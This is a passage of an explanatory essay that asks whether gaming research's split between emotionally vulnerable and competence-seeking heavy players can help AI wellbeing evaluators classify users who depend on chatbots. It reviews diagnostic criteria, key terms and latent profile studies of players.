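# Emotional and competence-driven dependence on chatbots: can a distinction from gaming research sort users?

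## The question and the terms it needs

A person is dependent on a chatbot, a conversational AI system such as ChatGPT, when they find it hard to do without it, whether for company or for work. Researchers have studied this dependence largely with ideas from older research on excessive video gaming, including a distinction between two kinds of heavy player. Emotionally vulnerable players play more because gaming relieves distress such as anxiety, low mood or loneliness, while competence-seeking players play more because it makes them feel capable. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, surveyed 2,934 people in China and the United States and concluded that problematic use of generative AI resembles the emotional kind and not the competence kind. If the distinction carries over to chatbots, it could help people who test AI assistants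 for their effect on users' wellbeing decide which heavy users are a cause for concern.

Nadia and Piotr are two invented users. Nadia has moved to a new city where she knows nobody. She talks to a chatbot about her day from eleven until one every night because it makes her flat feel less empty. Piotr spends the same hours with a chatbot building an app for his cycling club, and he carries on because each fix suggests another improvement and he enjoys getting better at it. Both sleep too little, and both would be upset if the service went down. In a usage log they look identical. Should an evaluator count them as the same case?

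*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a real case that resembles Nadia's but is much more serious. A 30-year-old woman turned to a chatbot for emotional support during an unhappy period in her marriage. Over several months, her occasional use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and at first she felt better for it. She later developed a paranoid psychosis, although Treuer and Incze stress that one case cannot establish the cause. She was also a perfectionist software developer, so anyone guessing from her job would have grouped her with Piotr. Hours of use are no better a guide, because similar amounts can go with casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out.

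A person's reason for using a chatbot may change what would help them. For gaming, the American Psychiatric Association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026) advises clinicians to find out whether a patient plays because of craving or to cope with emotional difficulties before choosing a treatment.

### What the gaming diagnoses require

Internet gaming disorder (IGD) is a proposed condition in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. The American Psychiatric Association added it in 2013 to the section for conditions that need further research, where it sits beside caffeine use disorder. Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, give its nine criteria, which in plain words are:

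1. preoccupation with games;
2. withdrawal symptoms, such as irritability or sadness, when games are unavailable;
3. tolerance, meaning a need to spend more and more time playing;
4. failed attempts to control the playing;
5. loss of interest in earlier hobbies;
6. continued play despite known problems;
7. deceiving family members, therapists or others about the amount of play;
8. play to escape or relieve a negative mood;
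9. a relationship, job or opportunity lost or put at risk.

A diagnosis would require at least five of the nine criteria within a year, together with significant impairment or distress. There are 256 ways to meet five or more criteria, and two people who each meet exactly five may have only one in common. Nagata and colleagues report this looseness as a major criticism of IGD, but note that most DSM-5 diagnoses share it. The proposal covers only gaming, and the American Psychiatric Association excludes general internet use, social media and smartphones from it.

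Only the eighth of the nine criteria gives a reason for playing, and that reason is emotional. The others concern what a person does, feels without the game or loses because of it. If an evaluator rewrote the list for chatbots, Nadia would meet the eighth criterion and Piotr would not, but no criterion would cover Piotr's use of the chatbot to get better at something. A questionnaire modelled closely on the nine criteria can therefore detect an emotional motive but not a competence motive.

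Escape from bad moods, the criterion that names a motive for playing, is a weak sign of gaming disorder because many people with no gaming problem also play to forget a bad day. In *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* (2021), 29 international experts rated the criteria over three rounds until they reached a set level of agreement. They judged that neither escape from bad moods nor tolerance could separate problematic from non-problematic gaming.

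The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a shorter definition in its International Classification of Diseases, the ICD-11. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, gaming disorder is a pattern of gaming with impaired control, increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuation or escalation despite negative consequences. It must cause significant impairment and would normally have lasted at least 12 months. The fuller wording, reproduced in *Increasing important roles of child and adolescent psychiatrists*, accepts marked distress as an alternative to impairment and allows a shorter period when symptoms are severe. The 29 experts thought most of these guidelines were valid and clinically useful. The guidelines don't mention motive, so a clinician who applied them to chatbots would not need to know why Nadia and Piotr log on to judge whether they had lost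 control and come to harm.

### Addiction, problematic use, dependence and heavy use

Heavy use means a large amount of use, whether or not it causes harm. Addiction has the strictest definition. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, ties it to loss of control, tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite negative consequences. Problematic use causes impairment or distress, and many researchers prefer this term because it doesn't imply that the person is ill.

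Dependence causes more trouble. In drug medicine it refers to the body's adaptation to a substance, and Sun and colleagues list it as a term for substances only, though they go on to discuss dependence on AI as well. Vasiliu applies it to chatbots as psychological reliance, with frequent use and a felt need but not necessarily any loss of control or clear impairment. Vasiliu then arranges the terms as a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top, each level including the one below. The pyramid does not quite fit the definitions. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day and suffers no impairment or distress would be dependent, yet would lack the problematic use that dependence supposedly includes. It is cleaner to let reliance and harm vary separately:

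| Term | Hard to do without? | Harm or distress? | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Dependence | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Problematic use | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Addiction | Required | Required | Required |

Dependence also differs in what a person relies on the chatbot for. Piotr's is instrumental, since he relies on it for tasks, thinking and decisions. Nadia's is relational, since she relies on it as a companion. Competence-seeking is a reason why use grows, and instrumental dependence can have other reasons behind it. For example, a student who hands every essay to a chatbot out of fear of failing has an instrumental dependence with an emotional cause. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found academic stress among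 the factors linked to over-reliance on AI for thinking.

The same review shows that the labels are unreliable. Dagnino and colleagues found that authors used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, and that some questionnaires did not measure what their titles named. A study of social chatbots took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. One questionnaire put "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" in the same scale as "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend". On a scale like that, Nadia and Piotr could get the same total by agreeing with different statements.

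Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis. Vasiliu confirmed in May 2026 that neither the ICD-11 nor the current DSM contains a disorder related to chatbots. Gambling disorder is still the only behavioural addiction that the DSM fully recognises. *Current Advances in Behavioral Addictions* (2024) names compulsive sexual behaviour, compulsive buying and problematic use of social media as further candidates, but not chatbot use. However, a talk at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting, covered by Psychiatric Times (2026), treated reliance on AI as part of an emerging group of behavioural addictions. The association is planning a new DSM but had set no timeline when it presented its proposals in January, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *APA unveils plan to digitize and overhaul DSM*.

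The manuals do not yet have much research to draw on. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, of 12 studies. They found that the evidence falls short of a distinct behavioural addiction, and they do not regard reliance on a chatbot for reassurance as a disorder in itself. Vasiliu warns of circularity, because high scores on a chatbot questionnaire built from the criteria for an existing addiction may reflect those criteria more than any new condition.

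### What an evaluation can classify

A wellbeing evaluation tests whether an AI system's behaviour harms or supports its users' mental health, relationships and independence. It can assess three things, each of which requires different evidence.

The smallest is a single reply. Suppose a user writes at one in the morning, "I can't sleep, can we keep going?" An evaluator can mark whether the reply encourages the user to rest or to stay, but can't tell from the message whether Nadia or Piotr wrote it.

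An evaluator who reads the whole conversation can also see whether it keeps returning to loneliness, whether the assistant ever mentions other people in the user's life, and whether the assistant keeps suggesting improvements after the user has said the project is finished. But one evening is a small sample. Piotr may have had a bad day and want to talk about it, and Nadia may need help with a spreadsheet.

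To classify a person, an evaluator needs weeks of usage history, the user's own account of why they keep coming back, and some measure of sleep, mood and contact with others. Phang and colleagues attempted a study on this scale in 2025. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, the study combined an analysis of millions of ChatGPT interactions with a four-week trial of nearly 1,000 people, and found that heavier use was associated with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less offline social contact. "Emotionally vulnerable" and "competence-seeking" describe people, so a test that consists of scripted prompts and scored replies can apply these labels only if its designers invent a user.

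### Groups that differ in kind and groups that differ in degree

Researchers often use latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people with similar patterns of answers, to identify kinds of user in survey data. The analyst assumes that the sample is a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own average answer to every question. A computer estimates the size and averages of each group, repeating this for two groups, three, four and so on. The analyst then compares how well the versions fit the data, with a penalty for extra groups, and keeps one.

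Suppose chatbot users rate two statements from 1 (never true) to 5 (always true). The table gives the average answers in two invented surveys.

| Survey | Group | "I use it to forget my worries" | "I use it to get better at things" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| First | B | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Second | C | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Second | D | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Second | E | 4.5 | 4.4 |

In the first survey, the groups differ in kind. Group A is higher on worries and group B is higher on getting better, so an evaluator can infer something about a person's reasons from their group. The second survey shows a severity gradient, with group E reporting more of everything than D, and D more than C. Replacing these three groups with a single score would lose almost no information.

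The method also gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. For group A this is

(size of A × fit to A) ÷ (size of A × fit to A + size of B × fit to B),

where "fit" is how likely the person's answers would be for a member of that group. If A and B are equally large and answers typically scatter by about one point around the average (a standard deviation of 1), someone who answers 4 and 2 belongs to A with a probability of 99.7%. Someone who answers 3 and 3 belongs to A with a probability of 57%. A researcher who then files everybody under their likeliest group will count both people as members of A, though for the second it was close to a coin toss.

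Finding several groups is weak evidence that there are distinct kinds of people. The method usually assumes that answers are unrelated to each other within a group. If people differ only in how severe their problem is, all their answers rise and fall together across the population. A single group cannot satisfy the assumption, so the method divides the continuum into several groups. Stronger evidence would be a crossing, where one group scores higher than another on some questions and lower on others. A crossing between worry and mastery can appear only if the survey asked about both.

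### The argument to be tested

The case for sorting chatbot users with the gaming distinction depends on four premises. These premises refer to markers, which are the answers or behaviours that researchers use to recognise a kind of user. For gaming, the closest markers are the escape motive (playing to forget problems) and the achievement motive (playing to advance or master the game).

1. Heavy players fall into an emotional kind and a competence-seeking kind.
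2. The same two kinds can be found among chatbot users.
3. The markers of each kind mean the same for chatbots as they do for games.
4. The markers describe the user and are not produced by the product.

Therefore a wellbeing evaluation can sort chatbot users by kind.

The claim about players is open to doubt because clinicians divide them in other ways. Ko, Király and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity of gaming disorder*, propose three types of patient and define none of them by competence-seeking. Chatbot users might fall into two kinds even if players do not, but researchers would then have to show it from chatbot data, without support from gaming research.

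The claim about markers is easier to overlook. A player has to play a game to master it. Piotr, however, can watch his app improve while the chatbot writes most of it, so "I use it to get better at things" may mean that he is becoming more skilled or only that he is finishing more work.

The last premise concerns whether a user's emotional need leads to chatbot use or results from it. Suppose Nadia's chatbot greets her by name each evening, tells her it has missed her and asks about the colleague she mentioned yesterday. After three months, she agrees with every statement about comfort and company on a questionnaire. She may have been lonely at the start and found relief, or she may have learned to seek company from the chatbot because of how it was designed. Her answers would be the same either way. In the second case, an evaluator who classified her as emotionally vulnerable would be attributing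 to her a need that the company's design had produced.

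## Emotional vulnerability and competence-seeking as reasons to play more

Emotionally vulnerable and competence-seeking players both spend more time on games than they used to, the former because playing relieves distress and the latter because it makes them feel capable. Being unhappy and playing a lot is therefore not enough to put someone in the emotionally vulnerable group. Someone with depression who has raced cars online for two hours a night since school doesn't fit, because their playing time hasn't increased. Someone who plays more because three friends bought the same game doesn't fit either. Skill alone doesn't make someone a competence-seeker, since an excellent player may play only for the company.

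Both explanations are claims about causes, so they could be tested by seeing what makes a player play less. Someone who loses interest in the game once their distress lifts was playing for relief, while someone who stops when there is nothing left to get better at was playing for competence. Researchers can seldom run such a test, and mostly ask players about their motives.

### How relief can lead to longer play

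Suppose a man who is behind on his rent spends an evening playing a game and doesn't think about money for three hours. This relief from worry makes him more likely to play again, an effect psychologists call negative reinforcement. The next day he still owes the rent, and he has lost an evening in which he could have rung the landlord. He feels worse than before, so he has more reason to play. *Perceived parental phubbing and Internet gaming disorder symptoms among adolescents* suggests that repeatedly turning to games to avoid negative emotions can become an automatic way of coping.

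Daniel Kardefelt-Winther proposed a broader account, compensatory internet use theory, in *A conceptual and methodological critique of internet addiction research* (2013). According to this theory, the trouble starts when people react to something painful or missing in their lives and an online application makes that reaction easy. For example, someone with too little company may look for it in an online game. The theory also implies that correlating loneliness with excessive play is not enough to explain it, because researchers also need to know what lonely people get from playing. Kardefelt-Winther's *Problematizing excessive online gaming and its psychological predictors* (2014) surveyed World of Warcraft players and suggested that some psychological traits may predict excessive play only because researchers examine them in isolation.

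Plenty of evidence links playing for relief to problematic play. *The Role of Avoidance Coping and Escape Motives in Problematic Online Gaming* (Melodia, Canale and Griffiths, 2020) reviewed 26 studies with more than 500 participants each. It found that playing to escape or avoid problems predicted problematic gaming, and helped to account statistically for the link between problematic gaming and loneliness, anxiety or low self-esteem. Few of the studies followed people over time, so the review could not establish what causes what.

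### Whether the distress comes first

If the man with the unpaid rent is typical, distress should lead to more disordered play later, and disordered play should lead to more distress. Falcione and Weber (2025), in *Psychopathology and Gaming Disorder in Adolescents*, tested both predictions using three yearly waves of data on 4,289 American adolescents who played games, from ages 11–12 to 13–14. Caregivers rated the adolescents' depression, anxiety, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), social problems and conduct problems, and six questions covered symptoms of gaming disorder. The model predicted each year's psychological symptoms and gaming scores from both scores the year before. This allowed the researchers to estimate how psychological symptoms predicted later gaming scores after accounting for earlier gaming scores.

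Adolescents with more psychological symptoms than their peers had slightly higher gaming disorder scores a year later. The standardised coefficient was 0.03 over the first year and 0.07 over the second. At 0.07, an adolescent one standard deviation above average on symptoms would score about 0.4 of a point higher on a scale from 6 to 36. Gaming scores did not predict later psychological symptoms in either year. When Falcione and Weber also controlled for impulsivity, bullying, family conflict and bad life events, only the second year's link remained, at 0.04, or about a quarter of a point. They defend the size of the effect by pointing out that 0.07 is about the middle of the range for models of this type. That is a fair defence of the finding as a group trend, but an effect this small is of very little use to a clinician working with one child.

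The study also can't show that the distressed adolescents were playing for relief, because the data contained nothing about motives. One of the six gaming questions concerned escape, so an unhappy child who played to forget could score higher for that reason alone. The model also compared adolescents with one another rather than testing whether a child played more after their own mood got worse. In Hamm (2025), *Video game addiction in teens likely stems from preexisting mental health issues*, Weber warns that the study cannot fully rule out a "downward spiral" in which each problem worsens the other.

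Earlier research conflicts on whether distress leads to gaming problems or results from them. According to Falcione and Weber, a review of 34 studies found that depression and anxiety looked more like results of gaming disorder, while ADHD was mainly a cause. Several later studies that accounted for people's starting levels found that depression and anxiety more reliably came first. There is therefore modest support for the idea that distress leads people to play more, but whether playing then adds to their distress is disputed. Even if it doesn't, an emotionally vulnerable player may play more because his circumstances get worse or he loses other sources of comfort.

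Some adolescents may play more for reasons other than relief or competence. Lopez, Lopez-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *ADHD and gaming addiction in adolescents*, analysed about 7,260 participants from the same American cohort and found that children with ADHD scored 1.3 points higher on gaming addiction on average. A child who finds it hard to stop may play longer whatever the reason for starting.

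### When escape helps and when it harms

Playing to escape is not always harmful. Marques, Uchida and colleagues (2023) reviewed 36 studies in *Escaping through virtual gaming* and found that escapist play was mostly associated with poorer mental health. But the review includes disabled players who described games as an effective way to escape the difficulties of their disability.

Strojny and Strojny (2026), in *Post-gaming return to reality*, studied what separates good outcomes of gaming from bad ones. They used an existing distinction between self-suppression, which is playing to shut out unwanted thoughts and feelings, and self-expansion, which is playing to gain good experiences. In surveys of 259 adults and 193 first-year students in Poland, self-suppression correlated with symptoms of gaming disorder at 0.40 among the adults and 0.45 among the students. The correlations for self-expansion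 were weaker, at 0.21 and 0.08.

They then added a measure of how easily people let go of a game afterwards and took up other activities. Among the adults, self-suppression alone accounted for 18% of the differences in symptoms, and the two measures together accounted for 51%. Among the students, the figure rose from 21% to 36%. Some of this gain probably comes from overlap between the questionnaires. A person who agrees with "I want to get back to the game as soon as possible" is close to reporting preoccupation, which is already a criterion of gaming disorder. Both surveys were also done at a single point in time, so trouble returning to daily life may be a symptom of the disorder rather than a cause. Still, the idea fits the man with the unpaid rent. If he escapes into a game for an hour, calms down and then rings his landlord, he hasn't neglected anything.

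### How mastery can lead to longer play

The competence route starts with a goal. A player wants to defeat a difficult enemy, practises for a week, succeeds and feels capable. Defeating the same enemy again means less to her because she now expects to win. She picks a harder enemy, which takes two weeks, and her playing time grows because she keeps raising her standards.

King, Herd and Delfabbro (2017), in *Tolerance in Internet gaming disorder*, found this pattern when they asked adult players open questions about what kept them playing. Their survey recruited 630 people and produced 1,417 written answers. No one, including the 20 players who met five or more criteria for IGD, described a need for more time as such. They wanted to finish a level, reach a rank or complete everything in the game. One 19-year-old who did not meet the threshold for IGD wrote, "The more I play the higher my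 expectation of myself becomes." The tolerance criterion for IGD, a need for more and more time playing, may therefore partly reflect the pursuit of harder goals. *Generalised Versus Specific Internet Use-Related Addiction Problems* likewise treats skill, progress and status as part of the "dose" that players increase.

At first this is positive reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it adds something pleasant. It may not stay that way. King and colleagues' players also worried about falling behind their friends, and the researchers suggest that problem players may keep going while bored or frustrated because they expect a reward soon. *The tolerance-related psychology and dynamic activity in the peripheral nervous system* compared 20 players with IGD and 26 healthy players:

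| What players reported | With IGD | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting more difficult challenges | 14 of 20 (70%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Fear of missing out | 15 of 20 (75%) | 1 of 26 (4%) |

The difference in fear was very large. The difference in wanting challenges was not statistically significant, but a study of only 46 players could easily miss a real one.

Fear of this sort creates a problem for the definitions. A player who logs on to stop worrying about her rank is relieving distress, so she would count as emotionally vulnerable even if she was content before she took up the game. The same would be true of every competence-seeker who starts to worry about losing. It makes more sense to reserve the label for people whose distress comes from outside the game.

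### Needs that games meet and daily life does not

Self-determination theory connects the two routes. According to the theory, everyone has three basic psychological needs: competence (acting effectively and achieving one's goals), autonomy (having a sense of choice) and relatedness (feeling close to others). Researchers distinguish an unsatisfied need from a frustrated one. A dull job may leave a person's need for competence unsatisfied, while a manager who calls them useless every day frustrates it.

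The need-density hypothesis applies this theory to gaming, predicting that problematic play is most likely when people's needs go unmet in daily life but are met well by games. Allen and Anderson (2018), in *Satisfaction and frustration of basic psychological needs in the real world*, found strong support for this prediction. IGD scores were highest among players whose needs were poorly satisfied in life and highly satisfied in games. Unexpectedly, they also found higher scores among players whose needs were frustrated inside games. Someone who keeps losing ranked matches may therefore be at risk even though the game doesn't make them feel capable.

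Later tests of the combined effect of unmet needs in life and satisfying games have had mixed results. Mills and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in *Exploring the Pull and Push Underlying Problem Video Game Use*. In *Are Video Games and School Conflictual or Complementary Contexts*, Bradt, Vermote and colleagues compared games with school among 309 adolescents who played daily, and other researchers count their results as support for the effect.

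Przybylski and Weinstein's *Investigating the Motivational and Psychosocial Dynamics of Dysregulated Gaming* (2019) is probably the most careful test of the need-density hypothesis. They published their predictions and analysis plan in advance, and surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds, 525 of whom played online games, along with a caregiver for each. Need frustration in daily life accounted for 13% of the differences in dysregulated gaming, which they measured with nine questions based on IGD. Low need satisfaction accounted for only 2.4%, below the 4% they had set in advance as the smallest effect worth attention. The need-density hypothesis also requires the link between frustration and dysregulated play to be stronger when people's needs are met in games, but the study did not find this.

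Their correlations also separate playing a lot from playing in a way that causes trouble:

| | Time spent playing | Dysregulated gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Needs met in games | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Needs frustrated in daily life | 0.11 | 0.39 |

Adolescents whose needs were well met by games tended to play longer, but they had few extra signs of dysregulation. Those with frustrated needs had many more. These two groups don't necessarily match competence-seekers and emotionally vulnerable players, because Przybylski and Weinstein averaged all three needs. An adolescent could score high on need satisfaction in games through friendship alone, and high on need frustration through feeling incompetent at school.

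Most of this research also relies on players' own reports at a single time. Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026), in *All BANG, little buck*, note that earlier tests, including Allen and Anderson's and one by Bender and Gentile, lacked frequent repeated measurements. They collected daily surveys and automatic records of play from 555 American players over 30 days, and examined about 102,000 sessions from 9,000 players of a pressure-washing game. They predicted, among other things, that people would be more likely to play in the 24 hours after reporting frustrated needs. Need-related experiences had weak or no links with when and how long people played. These results count against the idea that people reliably turn to games after a bad day. However, the data covered mostly ordinary players over short periods, so a minority could still escalate slowly over months.

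Self-determination theory also shows why it is a mistake to treat the two notions as alternatives, since competence is one of the needs that daily life can frustrate. Someone who feels like a failure at work and plays to feel capable is relieving distress by seeking competence. Marques and colleagues include a study of 1,785 online players in Taiwan in which frustration of the need for competence predicted escapism. A person who scores high on an escape questionnaire may therefore badly want to be good at something. In the opinion article *Internet gaming disorder*, Porcher (2024) matches achievement and skill development with the needs in the theory but finds no place for escape, and proposes that escape is a fourth need. A simpler explanation is that "escape" describes what a player is getting away from, while "achievement" describes what they find in the game, so one person can easily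 have both motives.

### Engagement and passion

Two older distinctions resemble this one. Charlton and Danforth argued in 2007 that researchers should separate addicted players from highly engaged ones. Thinking about a game all day, feeling excited by it and wanting more can be signs of enthusiasm. Conflict with other parts of life, withdrawal symptoms and repeated relapses are better signs of addiction. *The Reciprocal Relationships Among Impulsivity, Self-Control, Gaming Time, and Internet Gaming Disorder* cites emerging evidence that some intensive players develop neither the disorder nor gaming-related harm.

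The other distinction is between harmonious and obsessive passion. People with a harmonious passion choose an activity freely and fit it around the rest of their lives, while people with an obsessive passion feel they have to do it, even when it interferes with other things. Przybylski, Weinstein and two colleagues called this "having to versus wanting to play" in the title of a 2009 paper.

Neither distinction concerns why play grew, so neither can substitute for the division between emotional and competence-seeking players. An engaged player may be escaping a bad mood, and an addicted one may be trying to reach a higher rank. In King and colleagues' survey, a 21-year-old man who met the criteria for IGD wrote "I had to get better". He was seeking competence, but his words sound more like having to play than wanting to. Whether someone plays for competence or comfort does not show whether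 their play is harmful.

### Three players

Ruth's husband died in March. Before then, she joined her online group on Saturdays for raids, in which a couple of dozen players attack a powerful enemy together. She now raids six nights a week. She doesn't care what she wins, and when the others cancel she watches strangers play until she can sleep. Ruth is emotionally vulnerable in the sense defined above, but that alone doesn't show that her play is a problem. The group may be the best company she has at the moment. *Internet Gaming Disorder in Adolescents With Psychiatric Disorder* describes a much worse outcome. A 13-year-old boy in Paris became withdrawn after his father died, and around the same time he began to play a construction game. His hours grew until he gave up school and his other activities. The timing doesn't prove that he played for relief, and he may also have enjoyed what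 he could build.

Jonas is a second-year engineering student. He had good marks and no particular worries when he took up a competitive game, and within a year he was in the top 1% of players in his region. Staying there takes about 60 matches a week, and he has missed two exams. He is a competence-seeker, and if he has also lost control of his playing, he may well have gaming disorder. By May he has begun to dread emails from the university and starts another match whenever one arrives, so he now plays for relief as well. Researchers surveying him in October would have classed him as a competence-seeker, but by May they might class him as emotionally vulnerable.

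Samir lost his warehouse job last year and has applied for 80 jobs since. In the game he leads a group of 40 people who ask for his advice and wait for him before they start. He now plays twice as many hours as he used to. He would probably play less if he found a job in which people relied on him, which points to distress as the cause. He would also play less if the group chose another leader, which points to competence. The test fails to separate the two because he is distressed about feeling useless, and the game relieves that distress by making him useful. He would score high on both escape and achievement in a questionnaire, but so would a player whose two motives were unrelated.

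## Whether players fall into two kinds

If heavy players fall into two kinds, emotional and competence-seeking, some should play mainly to escape, others mainly to achieve, and few for both reasons. Researchers have looked for these groups by asking players about their motives. None of the studies below tracked whether either motive led players to spend more hours playing, so they can show at most that the groups exist.

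### Types that clinicians have proposed

The label "emotionally vulnerable" appears in a typology of problem players that Lee, Lee and Choo published in 2017. The typology has three named types (impulsive or aggressive, emotionally vulnerable, and socially conditioned) and a remainder for players who fit none of them. It is based on a review of earlier work rather than a sample of players, so it is a proposal about how players might divide. Ko and colleagues later compared it with their own typology.

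The scheme contains no competence-seeking type. A player who isn't emotionally vulnerable could be impulsive or play because of his social surroundings, so ruling out one type doesn't put him in a competence group.

In 2013, the DSM-5 stated that there were "no well-researched subtypes" of internet gaming disorder (quoted in Griffiths, 2017, *Conceptual Issues Concerning Internet Addiction and Internet Gaming Disorder*).

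Ko and colleagues drew their three types from about 400 patients at psychiatric clinics in Taiwan and Japan over ten years. About 80% were male and three-quarters were under 18. The first type is impulsive boys and men with ADHD, the second is patients with low mood and poor ways of coping, and the third is isolated patients with social anxiety. The last two types could both count as emotionally vulnerable, but they need different help. Ko and colleagues recommend treating depression promptly when it is severe, while isolated patients may also need social skills training or job coaching.

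Achievement comes up only in the description of the impulsive patients. People with ADHD tend to prefer small, immediate rewards to larger, later ones, and games provide frequent small successes. A boy with ADHD might truthfully tick "I play to achieve" on a questionnaire. Ko and colleagues would first treat his attention problems, because they regard poor impulse control as the reason he can't stop playing.

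These types come from clinical experience, and Ko and colleagues ask for statistical tests on larger samples. Clinics may also see few contented players who just want to get better at a game, so the lack of a competence type among patients is weak evidence that there is none among players in general.

### Studies that found achievers and escapers

The best evidence for the division comes from Billieux, Thorens, Khazaal and colleagues (2015), in *Problematic involvement in online games*. They surveyed 1,057 players of an online role-playing game about their motives, impulsivity and self-esteem, and monitored what the players did in the game. They used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar scores. It resembles latent profile analysis, but its usual versions assign each person to one group instead of giving the probability that they belong to each.

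Five groups emerged. Three had problems with their gaming: "unregulated achievers", "unregulated escapers" and "hard-core gamers". The other two, social role-players and recreational players, did not. *Internet Gaming Disorder Clustering Based on Personality Traits in Adolescents* summarises how the groups scored, and its summary gives this picture of the three with problems:

| Group | Achievement motive | Escape motive | Impulsivity | Self-esteem |
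|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated achievers | High | Not a defining feature | High | High |
| Unregulated escapers | Low | High | High | Low |
| Hard-core gamers | High | High | High | High |

The achievers and escapers differ in kind, since each group has a motive that the other lacks. Ruth, the widow who doesn't care what she wins, would fit among the escapers. Jonas would have fitted among the achievers before he began to dread the university's emails. But the hard-core gamers have both motives, so they don't fit a division into two kinds. All three groups were highly impulsive, unlike the two groups without problems. In this sample, motive distinguished the players with problems only from one another.

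Chew points out two limits of the study in *Problematic gaming* (2026). All the participants played World of Warcraft, and the questionnaire used to identify problems measured internet addiction in general rather than gaming addiction.

Larrieu, Billieux and Decamps (2022), in *Problematic gaming and quality of life in online competitive videogame players*, found a similar division across 24 competitive games. Their 256 French-speaking adults played for almost 28 hours a week on average. The researchers grouped them by seven motives, including escape, competition and skill development:

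- 108 recreational players, who scored lower on every motive except having fun;
- 79 competitive players, who scored higher on competition, skill development and social motives;
- 69 escapers, who scored higher on escape, coping and fantasy.

The competitive players and the escapers had more symptoms of IGD than the recreational players, but only the escapers had poorer psychological health. The escapers were also more neurotic and less outgoing. The three groups did not differ significantly in how long they played. Larrieu and colleagues concluded that the competitive players were healthy enthusiasts and that an IGD questionnaire would wrongly flag them.

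The evidence doesn't quite show that someone testing chatbots could use motive to identify the heavy users who need help. The players volunteered through gaming forums and answered only once, so the escapers may have been unhappy long before they played so much. The competitive players also did not differ significantly from the escapers in physical health or social relationships. Larrieu and colleagues measured quality of life, which would not necessarily reveal a failed exam or a lost job.

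### When the escapers are also the keenest achievers

In *Gaming Motivation and Negative Psychosocial Outcomes in Male Adolescents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) followed players over time and used the same labels, but found a different underlying pattern. They surveyed 929 boys at two vocational schools in southwest China and excluded those who already had any of the three psychological problems the study planned to track. They then used latent profile analysis to group the rest by self-esteem and three motives: escape, relationships, and advancement (gaining power, wealth and status in the game). A year later, 761 of the boys answered again.

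| | Recreational | Achievers | Escapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys at the start | 453 | 401 | 75 |
| Advancement motive (1 to 5) | 1.95 | 3.59 | 4.03 |
| Escape motive (1 to 5) | 1.69 | 2.02 | 3.82 |
| Social withdrawal a year later | 5.2% | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Anxiety or depression a year later | 3.9% | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| Self-destructive or identity problems a year later | 4.1% | 6.3% | 21.5% |

The escapers wanted to advance even more than the achievers did. They also had the strongest relationship motive and played the longest, at almost 20 hours a week. They were set apart by playing to escape and by their lower self-esteem. Sorting these boys by advancement scores alone would have grouped the most vulnerable ones with the achievers.

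The follow-up suggests that playing to escape matters. Achievers were about twice as likely as recreational players to become withdrawn, but their risk of developing anxiety or depression was not significantly higher. Escapers had a higher risk of all three problems. The numbers are small, though, as 16.9% of the escapers who answered again is 11 boys. Wang and colleagues excluded boys whose problems were already serious, but milder distress at the start could have led both to playing for escape and to the later problems.

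Jildenstål, Kapetanovic and Gurdal (2026), in *Motivational Profiles of Adolescent Gaming and Their Associations with Psychopathology and Well-Being*, also found no group that played mainly to escape. They analysed seven motives among 484 Swedish players aged 14 to 17 and settled on four profiles. Three differ mainly in overall level, with low, moderate or high scores on all the motives. The fourth, with 90 adolescents, scored relatively high on competition and low on escape. The highest-scoring group, only 22 adolescents, had especially strong escape and coping motives but scored high on the other motives too.

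In both studies, then, some players wanted to achieve without wanting to escape, but no separate group showed the opposite pattern. Other research on young players is mixed. According to Jildenstål and colleagues, a large Finnish study by Meriläinen and colleagues found escapist, achiever and recreational profiles among 11- to 14-year-olds. Kim and colleagues found four profiles among Korean players, two of them highly motivated. One of these two had the most symptoms and combined strong escape and fantasy motives with little interest in playing for fun. The other functioned well, and the two differed partly in whether players still enjoyed themselves.

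### Studies that found only more and less

Chew expected to find different types of problem player and did not. The study used a survey panel to recruit 1,001 people in Singapore aged 18 to 40, matched to the population by sex and ethnicity. Anyone who had played any game in the past year could take part. A cluster analysis of the seven motives, together with depression, anxiety and stress, produced three groups:

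| Average score (possible range) | High risk (248 people) | Moderate risk (496) | Low risk (257) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape (4–20) | 15.9 | 11.9 | 6.5 |
| Competition (4–20) | 15.2 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Skill development (4–20) | 15.6 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| Depression (4–16) | 10.9 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Symptoms of IGD (9–45) | 28.6 | 20.2 | 14.0 |

The groups differ in severity, and their order is the same on every measure. Playing to compete also correlated with depression, at 0.39, not far below playing to escape, at 0.45.

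Chew goes further than the results allow in concluding that problem players are alike and that treatment for adults need not be tailored to subtypes. The analysis divided all the players in the sample, including people who barely play, and the most obvious difference in such a sample is how much people care about gaming. The high-risk group of 248 people could still include both achievers and escapers, and researchers would have to divide that group again to find out.

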